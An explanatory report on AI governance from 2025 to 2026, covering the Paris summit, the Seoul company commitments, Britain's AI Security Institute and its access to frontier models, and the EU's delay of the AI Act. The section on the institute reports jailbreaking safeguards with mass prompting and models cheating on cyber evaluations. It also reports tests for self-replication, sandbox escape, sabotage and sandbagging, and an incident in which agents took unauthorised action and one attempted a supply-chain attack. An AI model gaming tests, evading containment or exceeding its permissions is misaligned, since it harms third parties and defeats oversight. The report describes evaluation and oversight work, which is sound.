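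This is a fair description of the statement. Most of the passage on governance lists work under way in other organisations, and the signatories said almost nothing about deliberate attacks. But it does not fully explain Britain's refusal to sign. Britain had led the way in signing non-binding texts at Bletchley and Seoul, and it could have signed this one while saying it wanted more. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

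Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. A Downing Street spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US," according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). Downing Street also claimed not to know the American reasons or position, which is difficult to believe. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that the American objections were already public the day before, when Peter Kyle said that Britain was still negotiating and that the United States was an "unignorable force". Britain may have both paid attention to Washington and disliked the text for its own reasons, and no public document shows which mattered more.

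The United States did not formally explain its decision not to sign the summit's statement, the Law Gazette reports. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned against excessive precaution in regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, cites a report in the Times that American officials wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The final text mentions the last two but not existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many observers attributed the American decision to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. If these accounts are right, the United States found the statement too ambitious on social and environmental questions, while the United Kingdom complained that it was too weak on security.

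### The two promises from Seoul

By the Paris summit, 20 companies had joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, up from the original 16. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, kept a list of those that had published a safety framework. The table, from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the position soon after the summit.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
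| Published a framework (11) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Had not published one (7) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The seven companies with no framework included all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, France's best-known AI developer.

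A company could publish a framework and still omit parts of what it had promised, such as clear thresholds. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the content of the sixteen original signatories' policies and found that ten had left at least one component unfulfilled. It gave six companies an F and none higher than a B-minus. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, breaks down the same results as six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short. These results are compatible with METR's count, because METR recorded whether a document existed and explicitly did not endorse its substance. The Midas Project judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better policies, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

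The deadline probably still made a difference. Several companies published their frameworks only in the last days before the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies in December, ten months later, and Nvidia's was the only addition. This pattern is consistent with companies responding to a date when governments and journalists would be watching. But the French organisers made little use of the deadline. Campos and Touzet write that the official programme had no session for companies to report on their frameworks, and Ó hÉigeartaigh describes participants hurriedly arranging presentations in hotels around Paris. Companies that had missed the deadline never had to explain themselves to the governments they had made the promise to.

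The governments' own promise was weaker, and they produced even less. The Paris statement contains no threshold, no proposal for one and no new date. The companies that did publish frameworks had therefore set their own thresholds, and there was no official standard for judging whether these were too high.

Bengio's team did complete a third piece of work, the full International AI Safety Report, before the summit, with contributions from about 100 scientists. But the organisers gave it little prominence. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that they put the discussion of the report in a back room, and Campos and Touzet remember banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

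### Two judgements of the summit

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that the Paris summit abandoned the purpose of the series. Governments already discussed jobs, development and the benefits of AI at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. Bletchley had given them a place to take seriously the possibility that developers would succeed in building AI that matched or exceeded human abilities, and to prepare for the dangers. In his view, France replaced that discussion with topics already covered elsewhere, just as company leaders were predicting such systems within a few years. He also thought that the summit neglected the harms AI was already causing, which weakens the defence that France had merely moved from speculative risks to immediate ones.

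An analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership that helps developing countries with online trade, takes the opposite view, presenting the summit as a return to questions that affect people now, such as employment, consumer protection and the power of a few technology companies. It also cites Vance's argument that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Both sides agree that the signatories did little for the Seoul commitments. The eTrade analysis describes the diplomatic term "noted" as just short of ignoring them, but treats this as progress.

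The better argument for a wider agenda is about who gets to decide. Most countries have no frontier developer and could contribute little to a negotiation about when to stop training a model, but the results will affect their citizens. Velasco and colleagues, who wanted the series to keep its focus on advanced AI, recognised that outsiders could see a small summit as a club of rich countries making decisions for everyone else. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in Paris against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the UN text of his remarks. A "have-not" government may reasonably care more about access to computing power than about a threshold for models it will never build.

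The list of signatories only partly supports this argument. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 are on the official Paris list; Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are missing. Of the other 36 states on the list, 21 belong to the EU, which had already signed at Bletchley as a bloc, so the expansion was smaller than it looks. It was clearer in Africa, where the number of signatories rose from three to seven and the African Union Commission also signed. China, which had not signed the Seoul texts, signed in Paris. Dennis and colleagues had considered its return essential because the summits were the only international AI forum outside the UN in which China saw itself as a founding member. They had considered American participation just as essential. The United States sent its vice-president but refused to sign.

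France could have invited all these countries without dropping the follow-up to Seoul. A session for company reports would have taken a few hours in a week that also included two science days, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events. Participation did grow, which gave France a good reason to add subjects, but this does not explain why the organisers set aside promises that governments and companies had already made.

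### Proposals to give the series a fixed focus

Several researchers had anticipated this problem and suggested ways to limit the host's freedom. Dennis and colleagues wanted governments to agree in Paris to focus the summit series on the trust and safety of advanced AI. They suggested choosing hosts two summits ahead and pairing a leading AI country with another country each time, so that the series would not belong only to the few states with frontier companies. They also wanted each summit to check progress on earlier commitments, which they thought might matter more than making new ones.

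Velasco and colleagues offered a more detailed design. Each summit would have two tracks:

- The first would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. Its members might be 15 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU, with leading AI companies taking part or observing. The members would set the agenda together.
- The second would be open to many more countries and would cover the use of AI in the public interest. The host would choose its subjects.

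A "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts would coordinate the work under a multi-year plan, and a small permanent team would keep records and follow up on promises. Countries would bid to host, and hosts would be chosen two years in advance, rotating between regions. Leaders would meet annually, with a technical meeting in between.

The plan had unusually broad support. Its 30 authors included Bengio, staff at Google DeepMind and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, although not all of them endorsed every recommendation. The plan would have let France hold almost the same summit while protecting the work on frontier risk. The main difficulty, according to the memo, was political. Governments would have had to give up some control over future summits, and leaders might lose interest in hosting a meeting they could not adapt to their own priorities.

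The governments in Paris adopted none of this in their statement. They did not settle what future summits would cover, who would belong or how to choose a host, and their list of forthcoming AI events omitted the next summit in the series. India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, became the next host, and this gave some of the continuity a troika would provide. It scheduled its summit for February 2026, a year after Paris, which matched the annual schedule that Velasco and colleagues preferred. But no rule required either arrangement, and later in 2025 the ITU still described a more formal structure as a recommendation.

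After Paris, even people who thought the summit had failed on safety disagreed about whether to repair the series. Campos and Touzet supported the two-track plan. They suggested that, if it failed, a new forum could start with technical exchanges like those governments held on nuclear energy at a conference in Geneva in 1955. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because covering extreme risks, economic growth and inclusion together would produce weak results on all three. He wanted separate talks on the security of the most advanced models, building on cooperation between the British and American institutes. He thought the Trump administration would find such talks easier to accept because they would not require broad regulation of how people use AI.

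## Britain's AI Security Institute and the international bodies around it

The leaders who met in Paris dropped most of the safety agenda, but three technical bodies from the first two summits continued it: Britain's testing institute, a network of similar institutes abroad, and the scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. They could continue because none of them needs a new agreement at each summit. They do need money and staff, and the British institute also needs companies to let it examine models before release.

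### How the institute tests a model

The AI Security Institute's tests depend on what developers agree to share. In September 2025 the institute wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its researchers do not learn how companies trained their models, so they have to discover most of what they know about a model by giving it tasks.

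The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems and explains the main types of task used. The simplest are question sets. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the experts' biology score in early 2024.

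A model that answers questions well may still be little use in a laboratory, so the institute also asks models to write full instructions for an experiment. Automated graders score the instructions out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. To check the grading, the institute had some of the instructions tested in a laboratory. It also compared two groups of non-experts who wrote instructions for recovering a virus. One group had help from AI models, and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a workable version were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI models.

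To test hacking ability, researchers let a model act as an agent inside a simulated computer network. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The Star reports that in spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

Another team attacks the safeguards that are supposed to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A reporter watched four experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. It passes its findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the work is getting harder for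 some kinds of request. Its experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier.

The scores are less exact than they look. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model seem more capable than it is. It also found that models solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a low score may only reflect a tight limit on computing power.

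Developers take part in the institute's tests voluntarily, as Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, confirmed in a written answer in October 2025 (Parallel Parliament). *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) compares the tests to crash-testing a car or trialling a drug. A regulator can keep an unsafe car or drug off the market, but the institute can only report its findings to the developer and the government.

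Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test took place. Google gave the institute Gemini 3 before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also given the institute their latest models before release. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament. MPs have also had trouble questioning the institute directly. In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away.

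### Staff and money

In June 2023 the British government's technology department employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute hired 23 more between October 2023 and February 2024 and had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees in all roles, including some from the intelligence agencies. It pays most of them no more than £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

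The institute's funding began with the original taskforce's £100 million. In June 2025 Starmer's government allocated another £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Ministers took this from the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so a programme for economic growth was funding safety testing. By May 2026 the institute's government funding had reached £360 million. In October the government of Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer in July, announced another £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

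These sums cover several years and may overlap, so they do not show the institute's annual budget. The Star compared the £360 million with the roughly $10 million that the American testing body will receive in 2026, which for the same reason makes the gap look larger than it is. Still, each of the three prime ministers put new money into the institute, and none passed a law on frontier AI.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

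Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that "Security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and matched what the public would expect of such a body. Many observers will suspect that the United States also influenced the change, because JD Vance had just dismissed the subject of safety in Paris. Kyle's letter did not mention the United States, and the timing alone is not enough to show whether it had any influence.

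The institute's remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said other programmes in his department would deal with. He added a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish them openly. Citing Bengio's report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not safely ignore this. He kept this subject in the remit, although it seemed the one most likely to be dropped under the new name.

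The AI Security Institute gave up little of its work when it was renamed. Its dated list of posts goes back to February 2024, and no post from before the renaming appears to be about bias or free speech. Afterwards it continued to study topics only loosely related to security, including how voters use chatbots, why models flatter their users and how much AI raises productivity at work.

The institute published more about loss of control after it was renamed. Of the 25 or so earlier posts, only one is mainly about this risk, an August 2024 plan for structured arguments that a system is safe. At least 15 of the 70 or so later posts deal with it. They cover tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, break out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment), sabotage safety research or deliberately do badly in an evaluation. In February 2026 the institute's Alignment Project, which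 funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million.

A list of posts is a rough measure, since the institute keeps much of its research private and its staff grew over the same period. Models also became better at acting without supervision, which gave researchers more to test. The success rate on the institute's simplified tests of self-replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the institute had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously. But the share of posts on loss of control rose as well as the number, which suggests that ministers had not quietly dropped the subject. They also continued to defend it in Parliament. In October 2025 Lloyd included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's remit (*AI Security Institute*, 2025), and in March 2026 Narayan told MPs that many experts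 took loss of control seriously (Parallel Parliament).

In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation run by the AI Security Institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its evaluations and said that work remained. The incident made research into such failures look less speculative, but also showed that the government's testers could not yet contain every system they tested.

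### The network of institutes

The network that leaders had hoped for at Seoul started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain has coordinated it since December 2025, a minister told MPs in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The minister said it had ten member countries, a count that seems to include the EU, and named Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United States among them. Kenya was not in the leaders' group at Seoul.

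The new name drops "safety", as the British one did, but it is a fair description of what the members do. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise in testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats and aimed to improve their methods. They discussed evaluation methods again shortly before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and met in Seoul that July to work on best practice.

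This modest programme probably helped the network survive, because comparing ways to measure a model commits Washington to very little. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, yet the British minister still counted the United States as a member a year later. The other members gain little from the programme, however, because a shared method does not entitle them to test an American company's unreleased model.

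Governments have arranged closer cooperation in pairs. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The partnership continued after the United States changed presidents and replaced its institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025 both bodies worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the companies' safeguards, and in 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Britain also made an agreement with Australia's new institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

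### The International AI Safety Report

Britain's institute coordinates Bengio's assessment, which governments had requested at Bletchley. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, more than 100 experts have worked on the text, and over 30 governments nominated the advisory panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit.

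Because scientists write the text, its publication does not depend on whether a summit host likes the subject. The French organisers gave the 2025 edition little prominence, but they had no say over its contents and could not delay it. With Britain's support, the scientists also did not need a new sponsor each year.

Within two weeks of the Paris summit, Kyle relied on the assessment to justify keeping loss of control in the institute's remit. This is one clear case of the assessment giving a minister scientific support for a politically awkward position. It played no comparable role in the Seoul plan for shared risk thresholds, although agreeing on thresholds was one of the obvious uses for a common body of evidence.

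The arrangement relies heavily on Britain's institute to organise it, so a British government that lost interest could damage it quickly. The United Nations has also created a scientific panel on AI, with British support. Governments that prefer a UN body, where every member state has a voice, may eventually see less reason to support both.

### Access to models in 2026

By 2026 the institute's funding and research programme looked fairly secure, but its access to American models was much less so, as the record for that year's most important releases shows.

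| Model | Release or announcement | Institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April | Early access |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Before release, according to the government |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Before release |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld until American tests were complete |
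| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | End of September | Tests under way by 12 October |

The institute's greatest success was its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it feared people would use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. The UK government then used these findings in an open letter to business leaders, warning that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had previously assessed. Ministers also wrote that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, but the institute's estimate applied only to the length of hacking tasks that models could complete.

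The first warning about access came on 12 June, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic cut off all its customers for a time because it could not easily separate the foreign ones. On 16 June, a British minister told peers that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with Mythos and Fable before release, according to the Lords Proceedings. But that access preceded the order, which on its face would also cover British government scientists.

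In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before release. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. In reply, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

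Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser and by then the institute's director, confirmed the substance of the report in a letter to MPs, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Britain had therefore lost its special position, but Anthropic had treated it no worse than other foreign countries.

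Later that month Politico reported a likely cause. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. A senior US official defended this as "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But British testers had received Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Unless the American review of Astra had already finished, the policy may have been newer, or less consistent, than the official suggested.

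Washington restored Britain's access to new models in October after lobbying by Narayan, who was now AI minister, according to a Telegraph report summarised in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but he named only Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had already announced. He did not say whether the institute had since received Mythos 5.1. In the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he expressed confidence about future tests but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

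His caution was justified, because access still depended on the informal arrangements under which it had lapsed in September and resumed in October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans Narayan set out that day contained no new regulatory power and "no obligation on AI developers". A law like the one Kyle had planned could have created such an obligation, but American companies would have had conflicting instructions if the White House told them to wait.

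The institute can download open-weight models and test them without anyone's permission, as it did with Kimi K3, and no foreign government can easily cut off that access. In 2026 it estimated that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If American companies stopped cooperating altogether, British researchers could still study models roughly half a year behind the frontier. But attackers can download the same models, so the institute could no longer warn British businesses in advance, the way it did with Mythos.

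## The EU's simplification drive and the delay of the AI Act

Britain never turned its promise on frontier AI into law, but the European Union already had the AI Act. In July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone part of the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before companies that sell stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to meet most of their duties. It gave those companies 16 more months to comply and gave makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI 12 more months.

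### A more right-wing Parliament and a new priority

The European Parliament moved to the right in the June 2024 elections. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) remained the largest group with 188 of 720 seats, the Greens and the liberals lost heavily, and the groups to the right of the EPP won about a quarter of the seats. In July the new Parliament gave Ursula von der Leyen, an EPP politician, a second term as president of the Commission, which drafts EU laws. She therefore led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when the EU later changed course.

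The priorities of Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, changed. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that she had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it had missed out on digital technology. He called for up to €800 billion a year in extra investment and counted the EU's roughly 100 technology laws among the obstacles to innovation.

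National leaders quickly took up Draghi's argument. In October they called on the EU institutions to act on his findings and on a report about the single market by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. In a declaration from Budapest on 8 November, they demanded a "simplification revolution" with drastically less paperwork for businesses, according to the Council of the European Union. Draghi's report and the October call both came before Donald Trump's election victory, so that victory cannot have started the EU's drive for simpler rules, though it may have strengthened it.

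The Commission answered with "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several existing laws at once. It proposed ten between February 2025 and June 2026, on subjects including farming, chemicals and cars, and put AI in the seventh. Overall, it aimed to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025). The AI Act was an obvious candidate for simplification because it required a lot of documentation and most companies had not yet had to produce any.

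### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive before it moved to change the AI Act. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm from an AI system. For example, a job applicant might suspect that faulty screening software wrongly rejected her. In an ordinary claim for damages, she would have to prove that the developer or the employer was at fault, that she suffered a loss and that the fault caused it. This would be hard to prove because only the companies know how the software works.

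The directive would have made parts of this easier. If she showed that her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and could have presumed a breach of duty if the company refused. Once she had established fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the software's decision, if that was reasonably likely. She would still have had to show that the decision harmed her, and the company could have rebutted either presumption. The directive would not have made anyone liable without fault.

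On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at the Paris summit, which ended the same day. Officials must have drafted the decision before his speech, so the speech cannot have caused it, but the new American administration's views were already well known. Axel Voss, the German EPP politician steering the directive through Parliament, objected that the withdrawal would mainly benefit large technology companies.

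People harmed by AI still have some protection under EU law. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries, damaged property and lost data caused by defective products. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so the rejected applicant would have to rely on national law, or on existing rules against discrimination if they fit her case.

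### Requests for a pause

In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act. Early in July, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop". They wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start that August, and the rules for high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause.

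The Commission kept the date for the rules on general-purpose models but changed its mind about the date for high-risk systems within five months. In September Draghi said the high-risk stage should wait until the EU better understood its drawbacks. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany asked for a one-year delay. The Commission published its proposal for a delay the next day.

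Reuters covered the announcement under a headline about "Big Tech pushback" (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025, *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal*). Large American companies had lobbied for looser rules, but the EU's two largest member states and some of its best-known manufacturers had also asked for a delay, and the Commission would have found them harder to ignore.

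### The proposal of 19 November 2025

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of technical standards, which were late. The AI Act requires companies to achieve, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, but leaves much of the technical detail to European standardisation bodies. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

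Under the proposal, the Commission would first have confirmed that adequate standards and other support were available. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*, companies with stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after this decision, and companies with AI in regulated products twelve months after it. If the Commission did not decide in time, the rules would still have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

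The idea was attractive because companies would not have had to obey rules before they had the tools to do so, but it made planning difficult. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a client guide from the law firm William Fry, pointed out that nobody knew when the Commission would take the decision or whether the omnibus would pass, and recommended that companies keep preparing. Digital rights groups such as EDRi warned that the package could weaken oversight and delay the high-risk rules without a clear timeline, according to EPR's *European Commission AI Act simplification package*. The backstop dates limited the risk of an open-ended delay, though they also showed how long the delay might last.

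The Commission expected its digital package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to CIO Dive. That figure covers changes to rules on data and cybersecurity as well as AI, so it is a poor estimate of what companies would save if the high-risk rules started later.

### Parliament and the Council fix the dates

Parliament and the Council both had to approve the amendment before 2 August 2026, or the original rules would have applied while they were still negotiating to postpone them. They therefore separated the AI proposal from the rest of the digital package and dealt with it first, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Negotiations on the EU's privacy and data laws continued separately.

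The Council adopted its position on 13 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The position dropped the link to a Commission decision and turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones. Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update* lists the fixed dates. The Council's presidency argued that simpler AI rules were essential to the EU's "digital sovereignty", in an announcement reprinted in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*.

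On 26 March, Parliament chose the same dates by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its announcement. The EPP and the groups to its right together held fewer than 400 seats, so many members from the centre and left must also have voted for the delay. The 2024 election made simplification a higher priority, but it alone cannot explain such a large majority.

Under the Commission's plan, companies might have had to comply before December 2027 if the standards had arrived quickly. Fixing the dates gave up that possibility, but it also meant that the rules would start even if the standards were late again, unless the EU passed yet another law.

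The harder dispute concerned products such as machines, toys, lifts and medical devices, which already had to meet separate safety laws. Parliament wanted lighter AI Act duties where those laws overlapped with the Act. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but did not reach one because they still disagreed about products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*.

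Unlike makers of the other products, machine makers would no longer have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit, and it may limit them only where the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. This approach avoids some duplicate paperwork, but it relies on the Commission to finish much technical work on time.

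Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen since March, mostly because far more members abstained. Few voted against it either time. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the EU published it in its Official Journal on 24 July.

### What the final regulation changed

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the new dates.

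| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in products under other EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
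| At least one regulatory "sandbox" per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The legislators did not always accept the longest delay proposed. The Commission wanted to postpone the marking of AI-generated content until 2 February 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission's Proposal to Revise the EU's AI Rules*. Parliament wanted 2 November 2026, and the legislators compromised on December 2026. Providers of systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 got no extra time.

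In addition to the delay, the legislators eased some requirements for smaller firms. They extended several of the AI Act's existing allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. Both groups can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Small and medium-sized firms can also simplify parts of their quality management, the internal procedures that keep a system in line with the law. Previously, only the very smallest firms could do so.

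Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. A large company that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the maximum is now the lower of the two. This reduces the maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

Parliament and the Council added the bans, which were not in the Commission's proposal, after a scandal over users getting xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* also links the bans to the scandal. From December 2026, nobody may market an AI system in the EU for producing child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not consented. The ban also covers general image generators if people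 can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break this rule only if they set out to create the material.

The legislators also strengthened enforcement in one area. They gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI if it sold a hiring tool based on its own model, but a national authority would supervise a start-up that built such a tool on OpenAI's model. The AI Office can inspect the premises of companies it supervises under these rules, demand access to their systems and impose daily penalties until they comply.

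The EU loosened a rule that was already in force, although an independent online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, claims that it rolled back nothing of the kind. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Commission had wanted to go further and leave it to governments to encourage training.

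Parliament and the Council also kept a registration safeguard that the Commission had proposed to remove. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it falls within a listed area, for example because the system performs only a narrow administrative task. The provider must still enter the system in an EU database, though with fewer details than before.

### A hiring tool launched in October 2026

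Suppose that on 1 October 2026 a company starts selling software that ranks job applications. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply with the high-risk rules from the first sale. These would have required it to assess the tool's risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that a person could oversee it. The company could have certified its own compliance, because among the listed uses only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently require an outside assessor.

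Under the new timetable, the company has none of these duties in October 2026. It still has none when the rules start on 2 December 2027, unless it significantly changes the tool's design. The AI Act always exempted most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules began. By moving that date, the legislators extended the exemption to every hiring tool launched in the 16 months between the old start date and the new one.

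According to the regulation's recitals, one sale before the deadline is enough to protect the whole product line. A company could therefore keep selling the same hiring tool in 2028 or 2029 without assessing it under the Act. If it changed the design significantly after December 2027, it would have to comply in full. Companies will probably argue about which updates count as significant. Many hiring tools depend on general-purpose models that developers replace every few months, so a vendor might struggle to keep its tool unchanged for long.

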